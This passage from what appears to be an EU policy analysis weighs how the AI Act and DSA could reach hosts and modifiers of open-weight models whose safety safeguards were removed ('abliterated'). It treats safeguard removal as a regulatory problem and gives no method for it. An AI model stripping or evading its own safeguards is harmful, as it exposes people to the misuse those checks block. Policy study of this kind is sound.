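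| A host that serves an EU-excluded model through a bare API counts as its provider | Revised Guidelines | A court may object that the host did not develop the model |
| Removing safeguards counts as a significant modification, however little compute it took | Revised Guidelines | The modifier has to reduce risk only if the model has systemic risk |
| Weak safeguards count towards designation as a model with systemic risk | A delegated act changing Annex XIII | The new duties fall on the maker |
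| Hosts must refuse, report or filter certain models | Legislation | Legislators must first define which models |
| The AI Office can order a host to stop supplying a model | Legislation | Does not reach copies outside the EU |

Guidance would be the quickest of these options because the AI Office can clarify concepts in the Code without asking companies to sign again. It could explain, for example, that the "release and distribution strategy" in Measure 5.1 includes a maker's choice of hosts and the terms it agrees with them. A maker that licensed a dangerous model to a cloud provider with no filter would then find it harder to describe its safeguards as appropriate. But the measure lists filters only as an example, and guidance could not make them compulsory for every model.

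The Commission could revise its Guidelines to treat more companies as providers. If it replaced the one-third test with a rule about safeguards, Abliteration AI could become one. As long as GLM-5.3 has no systemic risk status, however, the company would only have to produce documentation, and whoever rents servers to it would still have no duty under the Act.

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to specify and update the designation criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, a rule it can adopt on its own unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Adding a criterion about safeguards could be challenged in court, because the Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and a court might see the addition as more than an update. If the criterion were upheld, more open-weight models could come under Article 55 and the Code's safety chapter. Their makers would have to reduce the risk before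 publishing the weights, but hosts could still carry copies that were already public.

The DSA is a better basis than Article 56 of the AI Act for a voluntary code that hosts can sign. Article 45 of the DSA lets the Commission encourage codes of conduct for the services it covers, so Hugging Face or a server company could join as a host. The signatories could agree on a standard form for notices about models, clear labels for abliterated ones and a fixed time for answering complaints. Such a code would deal mainly with illegal content, though most unconstrained models are legal. It would also be a poor fit for a managed endpoint whose operator chose the models itself, because the DSA's hosting rules probably do not cover that service.
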